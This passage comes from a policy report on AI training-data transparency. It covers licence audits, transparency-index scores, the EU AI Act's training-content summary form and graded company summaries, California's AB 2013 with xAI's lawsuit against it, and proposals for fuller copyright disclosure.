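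Even an accurate licence label may not be enough. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 96.5% of datasets with permissive labels lacked the full licence text those licences require. The 2023 and 2026 audits measured different things, so they can't show whether record-keeping has improved.

Lost records are an obstacle, but developers could recover many of them. Checking papers and repositories by hand for the 2023 audit cut the share of datasets without a stated licence from over 72% to 30%. Clarifying the licensing of a few popular datasets would also help a great deal, because in the study of supply chains, the top 10% of unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model acquired a licence that its dataset never had.

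A developer that doesn't know a dataset's licence can still name the dataset. Hugging Face provides a field for this, but only 7.1% of the models there declare their training datasets. All these audits also concern public datasets. Lost records can't explain why developers don't disclose the pages their own crawlers copied or the material they licensed under contract.

### Privacy and security

Publishing a whole training set could do harm. The data may include users' conversations and other personal information that people never meant to make public. It may also include pirated books, and putting those online would distribute them again. Attackers could exploit a list of the dangerous documents that a developer had removed, and knowing which sites the developer copies most would help anyone trying to plant text in a future model.

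These are good reasons not to publish the data itself, but weaker reasons not to describe it, because the total size, the mix of languages and the share of documents removed don't reveal anyone's conversations. Anthropic and Google cite security as a reason for withholding some of the information that the Foundation Model Transparency Index covers. Yet both describe how they protect their model weights from theft, a subject one might expect to be especially sensitive. Wan and colleagues think a company can give this level of detail with little or no loss of security.

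Privacy is sometimes a reason to disclose more. The same researchers found that the privacy policies of Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI don't explain whether or how the companies remove a user's data from their training data when the user asks them to delete it.

### The trend since 2023

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton, is the main attempt to track how much AI companies disclose. Companies get one point for each item they disclose, out of 100. In the 2025 edition, 34 items cover what went into a model, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its release and use. Two researchers score each item separately and settle any disagreement, and the company can then respond. Seven companies wrote their own reports for that edition, and the researchers compiled reports for six more from public documents.

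The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in December 2025. These averages don't show how much companies' behaviour changed, because the method changed too. The 2024 rise came partly from the researchers asking companies to submit reports for the first time, which brought out new information. For the 2025 score, they kept only nine of the 100 items the same, made many stricter and changed the list of companies.

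Other signs of growing secrecy don't depend on the wording of the items. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. AI21 Labs disclosed its computing and energy use in 2024 but later stopped doing so.

Training-data disclosure has also declined among the open models people download. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), models whose developers disclosed available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads on Hugging Face in 2022 but 39% in 2025. Because these figures are shares of downloads, part of the fall may come from users moving to popular models whose developers never published their data.

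Training data is among the weakest subjects in the Index. "Data acquisition" covers where a company got its data and how, and "data properties" covers matters such as size, languages and outside access. These are the percentages of available points that some of the companies earned in 2025:

| Company | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
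| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% |

No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The 2025 scores predate the public summaries that OpenAI and Anthropic filed under EU law, so both companies might now earn a few more points.

### What developers cannot disclose and what they choose not to

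Wan and colleagues argue that the spread in these scores points to "organizational choice". Lawsuits and competition affect the whole industry, yet one company earned every point for data and others earned none. This argument is partly persuasive, but companies differ in what they have to hide. A company that used pirated books would be supplying evidence against itself by describing its sources, which one that avoided them could do at little risk. Some of the spread may therefore reflect how companies collected their data rather than how much they value openness now.

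A developer can't report the origins of data if nobody recorded them, and it shouldn't publish private conversations. Its contracts may also forbid it to name a supplier. In that case, a company can generally still earn the Index's point by explaining clearly that a contract prevents disclosure. Even so, only IBM disclosed its licensed data sources. Developers could much more easily publish the data's size, languages and broad subject areas, and the share removed by filters, so keeping these secret looks like a choice.

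Developers that publish their data provide the best evidence of whether the obstacles are real. The research projects behind Apertus 1.5 and SwaFlow, the open models described earlier, have no market share to protect, so IBM, which sells its models, is a more useful example. In 2025 it earned all 34 points for what went into its model, including one for giving a third party direct access to the data and one for describing the data in enough detail for someone else to recreate it.

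IBM's example shows that a company can disclose this much and stay in business, but OpenAI or Anthropic might lose more by doing so. Granite is a small model for business customers, and the data recipe for a frontier model is probably worth far more to a rival. IBM also planned for disclosure by making the origin of its data a selling point. A developer that logs its sources, pays for its books and keeps private conversations separate before training will have much less to hide.

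## The European Union's public summary of training content

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. This requirement also applies to free and open-source models, although the Act exempts them from some other duties.

Companies fill in a standard template that the European Commission released on 24 July 2025. The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules. According to the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summary should help copyright holders and people whose personal data is in a training set enforce their rights. It should also help companies that build on a model judge how diverse its data is, and help researchers study its risks.

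Recital 107, part of the AI Act's introductory text, describes the summary as "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed", and it protects trade secrets. The Commission concluded that it could not require a list of individual works.

Critics thought the Commission conceded too much. The think tank Open Future had proposed its own version of the form. *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* welcomes the Commission's use of Open Future's categories but objects that broad ranges have replaced the exact dataset sizes the think tank wanted. The European Federation of Journalists published its criticism under the headline *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors* (2025).

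### What the form requires

The first part covers general information. The provider identifies itself and the model, names any earlier general-purpose model it modified to make this one, and gives the date the new model went on the EU market. It then picks one of three size ranges for each type of data. For text, the ranges are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The cutoffs are 1 million and 1 billion for images, and 10,000 and 1 million hours for audio and for video. The top of the middle text range is 10,000 times the bottom, and the highest range has no upper limit, so readers can't use this field to compare the sizes of very large datasets. The provider also describes the types of content and the languages, and states when it last collected data.

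The second part covers six kinds of data source:

| Kind of source | What the provider must disclose | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large dataset, with a link | The names of smaller datasets |
| Private datasets | Whether it has licences from rightsholders, and for which types of media; the names of other private datasets if these are already publicly known | Licensors, titles and contract terms; the names of datasets that are not publicly known |
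| Crawled pages | The crawlers' names, purpose and behaviour; the collection period; the top 10% of domains | The other 90% of domains; all individual pages |
| User data | Whether it trained on user data, and which services the data came from | The amount of data and the number of users |
| Synthetic data | The names of models on the market that generated it, and information about any others | The amount each model generated |
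| Other sources | A description, for example of books it scanned or data it paid people to label | Names and amounts |

A public dataset counts as large if, after filtering, it makes up more than 3% of the public data of the same type, such as text or images, that the provider used.

For crawled pages, the provider ranks the domains by how much content it took from each and lists the top 10%. Small and medium-sized companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large company that crawled a million domains would name 100,000 of them. An author's personal website would probably be left out, even if the company had copied every page of it. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they used content from a particular domain. Some readers found the scope of the 10% rule unclear, according to MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure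 requirement for AI models sparks confusion*.

Common Crawl leaves a bigger gap. It counts as a public dataset because a third party compiled it, so the 10% rule does not apply to the sites inside it. A developer could take most of its web text from Common Crawl without naming any of those sites. Anyone who knew which dated versions the developer used could look up the pages in the archive, but the form contains no explicit request for versions.

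The Commission requires little disclosure about licensed works because, it reasons, the rightsholders signed the contracts and already know about them. This is true of a publisher that licenses its archive, but the authors whose work is in the archive may not know about the contract.

The third part covers data processing. EU copyright law allows text and data mining (automated analysis of copied works) unless the rightsholder has opted out. The provider describes how it respected these opt-outs and, in general terms, how it kept illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material, out of the data.

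This form does little for the safety problems described earlier. It has no field for overlap between the training data and test questions. It covers the removal of illegal content, but not of legal material that could make a model dangerous, such as the biology texts in the filtering experiments. Nobody could use its list of domains to find 250 planted documents. The synthetic-data field is more helpful, since it identifies some of the models whose traits could have passed to the new one. But when one of those models isn't on the market, the provider has to describe that model's training data only if it knows what the data was and the information would help people exercise their rights or stop providers from avoiding the rest of the form.

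#### What regulators and business customers receive

The documentation that a provider keeps for the AI Office is more detailed than the form. For example, it gives the number of data points instead of a range and covers all filtering instead of only the removal of illegal content. Companies that build on the model get an intermediate version, and neither document is public.

Even the regulator's file is incomplete. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that developers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, but nothing requires them to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them.

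### Deadlines and fines

The duty took effect on 2 August 2025. A provider must publish the summary by the day a new model goes on the EU market, on its own website and wherever it distributes the model. If it later trains the model on more data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data makes a significant difference. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027, and they may leave gaps if they explain why the information is missing or too hard to recover.

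The AI Office could not enforce any of this until 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, entered into force on 27 July, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026). It postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but enforcement for general-purpose models began on schedule, as Mätzler confirms.

A provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The 3% limit seems unchanged by the amendments, since Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* gave the same figure a month later.

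For most of the first year, the biggest developers published no summaries. In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, a Tech Policy Press article, reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI still had none, although some companies had written a paragraph or two about training data elsewhere. Version 1 of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* is dated 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement began.

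### How researchers grade the summaries

The best evidence on the quality of these documents is *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, by Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026). Two of the three work at the AI Accountability Lab, whose August findings appeared earlier, and the third is at Mozilla.

They broke the form into 242 small questions, or metrics, and grouped these under two headings. Transparency covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. Usefulness covers whether readers can access and understand it.

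An evaluator scores each question 0, 0.5 or 1, and a second person checks the result. The evaluator then multiplies each score by a weight between 1 and 25, which reflects how much the answer matters. For example, a question about whether a date is in the right format has a weight of 1, while four questions about the list of crawled domains have a weight of 25 each. The evaluator leaves out questions that don't apply, then converts the total to a percentage of the points available and assigns a grade. According to Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz's *Methodology* (2026), 95% or more is an A+ and under 25% is an F.

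The researchers acknowledge that the weights are their own judgement. They also score optional fields as if they were mandatory, to reward providers that volunteer more. A provider that supplied only what the law requires would therefore lose marks, so a mediocre grade does not prove that a company broke the law.

#### From five summaries to 80

Blankvoort and colleagues first looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, and found none. In January 2026, they found four from other developers, plus a Microsoft document about its small model Phi-4 that had a similar structure but a different title. Google and OpenAI told Euractiv that month that they were still working out what the rules required, and Mistral did not respond.

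By early August the count was 39, and by December the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an online tracker, listed 80. The lab had graded 64 of these and was still working on the other 16. Here are some of the grades:

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus 1.5 | Swiss AI Initiative | B+ | A+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | NVIDIA | B | C+ |
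| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Ten of the 64 summaries earned at least a B+ under both headings, and none came from a frontier developer. No summary from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI or xAI scored above C+ under either heading. Twenty-seven of the 64 got a D+ or worse for usefulness.

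Phi-4's document deserved its grades. Microsoft answered one question about data by saying that it follows all relevant laws on personal information, and it omitted the entire section on user data. But because Phi-4 came out before August 2025, Microsoft has until August 2027 to publish a proper summary.

High grades are easier to get with simple data, so they reflect the kind of data a company used as well as its willingness to discuss it. Pleias' *SYNTH* reports that the French company trained Baguettotron and Monad on fewer than 200 billion tokens from a single synthetic dataset. Describing one dataset is much less work than describing tens of trillions of tokens from thousands of sources. Bria AI, which trained its image model Bria 3.2 only on licensed data, also did well, partly because the form requires little information about licensed data.

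The scores also do not show whether a summary is true. Correctness is one of the four parts of transparency, but Blankvoort and colleagues assume that an answer is correct unless something in the summary itself contradicts it. A provider that left a pirated dataset off its list would lose no marks until someone found out. A later section covers ways to check such claims against the data.

#### How many summaries are missing?

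The tracker also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which the lab couldn't find one. Fourteen are Google's, six are Anthropic's and four are OpenAI's. The lab calls this analysis preliminary, and the true number could be higher or lower.

It could be lower because one summary may cover several models if the content would be identical. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and AIAL concedes that OpenAI might not need a second one if Sol derives from Luna. Some of the missing summaries may also exist where nobody has looked. OpenAI put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act rather than with its model documentation, and AIAL found several other companies' pages more or less by accident.

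It could be higher because the list contains no Chinese models. As of August, the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax. ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent have since published summaries, but the tracker has no entry for Alibaba, Baidu or Moonshot, all of which have released prominent models.

A company that hasn't published a summary may still have disclosed plenty about its training data elsewhere. Four of the 46 models belong to IBM, which earned every available point for openness about data in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. But without the EU's form, rightsholders would still find it harder to compare developers.

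### A strong and a weak summary compared

Apertus 1.5, the open Swiss model described earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra show what separates a good summary from a poor one. The AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings* gives these scores out of 100, with transparency first and usefulness second:

| Part of the summary | Apertus 1.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| General information | 68 / 93 | 66 / 90 |
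| Public datasets | 100 / 100 | 46 / 7 |
| Private datasets | 100 / not applicable | 34 / 100 |
| Crawled pages | 80 / 100 | 73 / 24 |
| User data | 100 / not applicable | 74 / 50 |
| Synthetic and other data | 100 / not applicable | 89 / 70 |
| Data processing | 100 / 100 | 90 / 57 |
| The document itself | 87 / 68 | 85 / 65 |
| Overall | 86 / 96 | 66 / 47 |

**General information.** The two summaries are almost equally informative here, differing slightly in the contact details. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) gives an email address for requests about its language models, while OpenAI gives the street address of its Dublin office. OpenAI selected the largest size range for all four types of data: text, images, audio and video. It describes the data as multilingual, with strong English coverage and "substantial representation"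 of the EU's official languages, but doesn't list the languages.

The Swiss developers got full marks for the section on public datasets because they offer every training dataset for download. OpenAI states that it used public datasets of text, images, audio and video, but names only one, Common Crawl, as a source of text. It provides no link, although the form requires one.

The 3% rule makes this answer hard to believe for the other types of data. OpenAI could leave out every public image dataset only if none made up more than 3% of its public image data. That would mean it used at least 34 datasets, because 33 datasets of 3% each add up to only 99%. The same goes for audio and video. OpenAI may have used that many, but if it didn't, its list is incomplete.

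The lab treated the usefulness questions about private datasets as not applicable to Apertus, which suggests that its developers had little or nothing to declare. OpenAI describes data from third parties as "spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts", which would be true of almost any large dataset. OpenAI still scored 100 for usefulness here. The lab's main test for this kind of description is whether a non-expert can understand it, and OpenAI's sentence is easy to understand even though it contains very little information.

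**Crawled pages.** OpenAI answers most of the questions about its crawler. It names GPTBot, gives a collection period, and says it designed the crawler to obey robots.txt and not to get around paywalls. These answers are why its transparency score is only seven points below Apertus's. But where the form requires a list of domain names, OpenAI gives categories, such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals", so a newspaper could not tell whether its site was included. The categories don't appear to meet the requirement, although that is for the AI Office to decide.

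**User data.** Apertus again had little or nothing to declare. OpenAI ticked "no" when asked whether it had trained the model on users' interactions with "the AI model", but "yes" when asked about its other products, naming ChatGPT and Codex. Both answers can be true, because nobody outside OpenAI had used GPT-6 Astra before its release. But someone reading only the first answer could easily conclude that OpenAI doesn't train on conversations.

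OpenAI's best section on data sources is the one on synthetic and other data. OpenAI names three of its own models that generated data, but the word "including" before their names means there may have been others. It explains what its specialised models are for but doesn't describe their training data.

**Data processing.** OpenAI writes that its measures against illegal content "may include" automated filters, keyword rules and other tools. AIAL criticised this kind of wording in several companies' summaries because readers can't tell whether the company took a given step for the model in question. OpenAI is more specific about piracy, saying it used the US Trade Representative's list of notorious piracy markets as a signal for excluding websites.

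The comparison favors Apertus in one way, because its developers had decided to publish their data before they filled in the form. OpenAI would have to reveal something new to match them on public datasets or crawled pages. But the form already allows for trade secrets, and a link to Common Crawl or a list of languages would reveal very little to a competitor.

Blankvoort and colleagues asked the four providers with labelled summaries to discuss their January results, and only Apertus's Swiss team had responded by the time they wrote their paper. The team accepted the criticisms and promised to take them into account in its next summary, but that summary scored 86 for transparency, down from 90 for the original. The drop came in the section on crawled pages, and the score for general information stayed at 68.

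### The AI Office's inquiry

The AI Office issued its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, partly about these summaries. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. According to Euractiv, the Commission asked them how they comply with EU copyright rules. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about security, outside evaluators' access and how they monitor their models' use.

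Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the copyright requests were for developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered earlier informal questions. Neither criterion would have covered a company that published a vague summary and replied to the questions.

The companies have said little in public. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. But if a company doesn't answer a formal request from the Commission, the Commission can send another and then fine it for failing to reply. The Commission seems not to have fined any company over a summary by early December 2026, when the lab's tracker still described the investigation as under way.

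So far, enforcement seems to have produced more summaries but not better ones. OpenAI dated its summary for GPT-6 Astra 2 September, nine days after the requests went out and one day before the model's release, so this time it met the deadline. But the grading lab gave it the same score in every section as the GPT-5.2 summary from July. Anthropic's newest graded summary, for Claude Haiku 5.5, scored slightly higher than the one for Claude Opus 5, with 60 instead of 57 for transparency and 49 instead of 48 for usefulness.

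The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly, and it can request changes. The Commission has ruled out checking whether particular works were in the training data, so a well-written but false summary might pass. Mätzler reports that the Office has launched a complaints tool and a whistleblower tool, and an insider could use the whistleblower tool to expose a false summary. Missing information is much easier to detect, because the Office doesn't need to look at any training data to see that OpenAI has listed no domains.

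## California's training-data law and demands for fuller disclosure

California also requires developers to describe their training data, but it has no equivalent of the EU's form. Its law, AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, lists twelve subjects that a "high-level summary" must cover and lets each company decide how much to write about them. Elon Musk's AI company xAI (now called SpaceXAI) has challenged the law in court as unconstitutional. Many writers and artists want laws that require much fuller disclosure.

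### Who has to publish, and what

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) defines a developer as any person, company, or state or local agency that builds a generative AI system (one that produces text, images, video or audio) for the public, or substantially modifies one. Fine-tuning counts as substantial modification if it materially changes what the system does or how well it works, so a start-up that adapts another company's model may also have to publish a training-data summary. The law applies to free and paid systems released since 1 January 2022. It has no size threshold and no general exemption for open-weight models (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026).

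The developer must post the summary on its website before it offers Californians a new system or a substantial update. The summary has to cover at least these subjects:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose
3. the number of data points, which can be a general range
4. the types of data points, such as the labels used
5. whether the data includes anything under copyright, trademark or patent, or is all in the public domain
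6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information, meaning data about groups of consumers that doesn't identify anyone
9. whether the developer cleaned, processed or changed the data, and why
10. the collection period, and whether collection is still going on
11. the dates when the developer first used the datasets
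12. whether the developer used synthetic data

Six of the twelve items start with "whether", so a developer can answer much of the list with little more than yes or no. The first item, the sources of the datasets, could be the most revealing, but the law doesn't specify how precise the answer must be. A developer could give a list of websites or, more loosely, write "the public internet". The EU's form at least requires developers to name large public datasets and the most heavily crawled domains.

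AB 2013 goes further than the EU in a few places. It covers the purpose of all data cleaning, while the EU's form mainly covers copyright opt-outs and illegal content. It also defines training to include testing and validating a system, so the summary should describe the data used for tests. But the law doesn't require developers to list training and test data separately or report how much they overlap, which makes the summary less useful to researchers who worry about leaked test questions.

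The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity, systems whose sole purpose is operating aircraft in US airspace, and systems developed for national security or defence that only federal bodies can use. None of these exemptions covers an ordinary chatbot.

AB 2013 contains no penalty of its own. According to the law firm Jones Walker's *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026), the state attorney general can enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, a general law against unlawful business practices, but doesn't have to. Popular AI reports that the state's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce the new duty. The law's effect will depend on whether the attorney general is willing to sue companies over vague summaries as well as missing ones.

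### What OpenAI's summary reveals

The law firm Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) compared the summaries that OpenAI and Anthropic had posted by mid-January. OpenAI's short summary touches on all twelve subjects but names no dataset, giving only broad categories: publicly available information, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It also groups the data for all of OpenAI's systems, so a reader can't tell which data each model used.

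A novelist could not tell from OpenAI's disclosure whether the company used her novels, where it got them, or whether her publisher had licensed them. OpenAI states in it that some of its training data "may be protected by copyright" and that some is in the public domain. Almost everything published in recent decades is under copyright, so this means only that OpenAI did not limit itself to old books and public documents.

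She would learn slightly more from the company's EU summary for GPT-6 Astra, which names Common Crawl and OpenAI's own crawler. The two summaries also give different start dates for data collection. The California summary says around 2018 and the EU one says around March 2013, perhaps because the EU date includes other people's archives.

The summary is hardly more useful to a safety researcher. Hattingh (2026) argues in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that information about sources can help people assess the risk of data poisoning and the reliability of test scores. That is true of detailed information, but "publicly available information" doesn't narrow down which pages an attacker could have edited or which copies of a benchmark the model saw. The researcher also learns that OpenAI used synthetic data but not which models generated it, and so can't investigate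 whether those models passed on any traits.

Anthropic's summary follows the order of the law and explains more. For example, it states that the company uses a general-purpose web crawler and that text from the internet "incidentally" contains personal information. It names no datasets either.

Orr compares such documents to "transparency theater", legal scholar Evelyn Douek's term for disclosure that is mostly performance. That may be unfair to the companies' lawyers, who had to interpret a law that doesn't define "high-level" and has no official guidance. But Goodwin expected other developers to model their summaries on these two, so the least informative reading of the law could become standard.

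### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. The next day it posted a brief summary of its own, which it described as revealing no trade secrets, and it argued that the law would force it to publish more. It asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it while the case went on. To get one, xAI had to show that it was likely to win.

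On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal court for the Central District of California refused xAI's request to block California's AI training data law. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) describes the order in detail. Bernal rejected California's argument that xAI had no standing to sue, partly because the state would not rule out enforcing the law against the company. But he found that xAI had not shown it was likely to succeed on any of its three claims, which concerned trade secrets, compelled speech and vagueness.

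#### Trade secrets

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this property can include trade secrets. A trade secret must actually be secret and must be valuable because it is secret. In its complaint, xAI describes its datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public" (quoted in Simpson, 2026, *xAI v. Bonta*).

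Hattingh, writing before the ruling, separated two versions of the claim. The first is that AB 2013 takes xAI's property outright, as a state does when it builds a road across someone's land. Hattingh knew of no one who had won this argument over a trade secret. The second is that the law, as a regulation, damages the property so badly that it amounts to a taking. To decide this version, a court would weigh the economic harm to xAI, the public purpose of the law, and whether xAI could reasonably have expected to keep the information secret.

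Both versions depend on what a summary would reveal. If xAI had invented a better way to filter data, it could report that it filters its data without explaining how. Hattingh thought it would be very unusual for the contents of xAI's summary to qualify as a trade secret if the summary had to be only as detailed as OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

xAI's best point is probably about timing. California can argue that disclosure is a condition of doing business in the state, which a company can avoid by staying out. But the law also covers models released since 2022, and a company can't go back and decide not to release one. It has no exemption for trade secrets either, although some newer AI laws do.

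Bernal accepted that datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets, but xAI had written mostly about the AI industry in general. It conceded that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use", and it did not allege that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal on the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI can still try again with specific facts.

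#### Compelled speech

When a state makes a company publish something, it regulates the company's speech, which the First Amendment protects. The result often depends on which of three tests the court chooses. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set them out:

| Test | What the law must satisfy | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | It is narrowly tailored to a compelling state interest | The law rarely survives |
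| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*) | It directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | The law can survive |
| *Zauderer* | The disclosure is factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest, and not unduly burdensome | Most laws survive |

The last two apply only to commercial speech. Under recent decisions of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, a law that requires a company to address the public directly gets strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. Bernal thought AB 2013 probably concerned commercial speech, because the summaries would help people choose between AI models.

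xAI had two replies. It argued that consumers care how a product performs and not what data went into it. Bernal found it hard to believe that no consumer could use the information. xAI also argued that California's real aim was to root out bias in training data, which would make the law an attempt to control what models express. But the passage it relied on came from the California Labor Federation, a supporter of the bill, and nothing in the law itself mentions bias.

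Bernal seemed inclined to accept that the disclosures were factual and uncontroversial, but he did not apply the lenient *Zauderer* test because the Supreme Court has used it only for misleading advertising. He applied intermediate scrutiny instead and found it too early to tell whether California had demanded more than it needed. He wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning on this claim, which fell short of the likelihood it had to show.

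xAI's vagueness claim fared worse. The company argued that the law doesn't define "dataset", but its own complaint used the word throughout. Bernal did leave open whether a company must describe the data used to train other developers' systems when it licenses those systems or builds them into its product.

#### The appeal

xAI appealed, and Bernal paused the case in his own court. California told the Ninth Circuit that the summaries are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which 28 scholars and civil society groups joined, compares a summary to an ingredient label and asks the court to use the lenient test. xAI prefers to compare its data to the formula for Coca-Cola, as Swift (2026), in *xAI challenge to California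 AI training transparency law has national significance*, reports. In its reply brief, xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals about what to collect.

Neither comparison fits very well. Nobody could rebuild Grok, xAI's chatbot, from a summary like OpenAI's. But a food label names its ingredients, while OpenAI's summary doesn't name any datasets. Vaguer summaries make it easier for California to answer the trade-secret claim, but harder to explain how the summaries help a consumer choose.

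The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The question is fair because the law describes its twelve subjects as a minimum. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI, and AB 2013 remains in effect.

A win for California would only confirm that Bernal was entitled to refuse the injunction, leaving the constitutional claims undecided. A broad win for xAI would affect much more than training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as laws that such a win could endanger. The first two require frontier developers to publish safety plans. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer who worked on the brief for California, thinks the courts will probably side with the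 state.

Earlier Ninth Circuit cases give some support to that view. In 2019 the court upheld a city's rule requiring shops to warn customers about radiation from phones kept in pockets. In 2024 it blocked a California law that made social media companies report on how they handle subjects such as hate speech and misinformation. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that laws are legally safer when they require facts about a product than when they require a company's opinions on contested subjects. Most of the twelve subjects in AB 2013 are plainly factual. But the court has also struck down cancer warnings because scientists disagreed about the risk, so "uncontroversial" can be a hard standard to meet.

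### Proposals to identify individual works

Even if AB 2013 survives, its disclosures won't show a writer whether a developer used her book. AB 412, a bill that California legislators began debating in March 2025, was meant to provide that information by requiring developers to track and disclose every registered copyrighted work they use in training.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected at once. In *California's A.B. 412*, Mullin (2025) called this "an impossible standard" that could crush start-ups and leave AI to the biggest companies.

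The objection is strong for web text. A crawler records the address of a page, but not whether someone has registered the copyright in what's on it. One page may contain an article, a photograph and a long quotation, each with a different owner. The audits of public datasets described earlier found that developers often can't determine the licence of data they downloaded. Matching billions of pages to copyright records would be a huge job, and Google could pay for it far more easily than a company of five people.

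It is weaker for books. The list of works in the *Bartz* settlement shows that it's possible to identify books on a large scale, at least with $1.5 billion at stake. A developer that buys or scans books should also have a record of their titles.

A developer could help rights holders more cheaply by publishing the addresses and file names it already has and letting people search for their own work. The teams behind Apertus and SwaFlow, which are much smaller than OpenAI, publish far more than that. Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI* argues that regulation should support the open sharing of large datasets for research and set a minimum level of transparency whenever a developer uses other people's data. Hugging Face has good reason to care about burdens on small developers, since many of them share their models on its site, but the minimum it proposes is much more modest than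 what AB 412 demands.

Lawmakers can also vary the disclosure duty by size. The EU lets small and medium-sized companies list fewer domains. A bipartisan group in the US House of Representatives has proposed the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which would have the Federal Trade Commission set training-data rules only for "high-impact" models. Such a law would spare most start-ups, but it would also miss a small company that trained on a large pirate library.

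The TRAIN Act, introduced in the US Senate in July 2025, would let rights holders demand a developer's training-data records. The developer would have to answer questions about particular works instead of identifying everything in its data, which should cost a small company less unless a large publisher asks about its entire catalogue. But the developer would still need searchable records, and rights holders would need to know which developer to ask. That would be hard for the many artists who aren't sure whether any developer has used their work.

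### The British debate

The UK has no law like AB 2013. Phelan's petition to Parliament, *Protect creators' rights*, opened in April 2026 and called for a law requiring developers to disclose the copyrighted works they train on. The disclosure would have to be detailed enough for creators to identify their work, enforce their rights and negotiate licences. By 12 August the petition had passed 10,000 signatures, the threshold for a government response.

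The government replied on 27 August. It agreed that more transparency "can help right holders assert their rights" but did not commit to a law. Its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in March, had found support in the creative industries for transparency but disagreement over what developers should disclose and how disclosure would work. The government had therefore decided to do more work before choosing a long-term approach.

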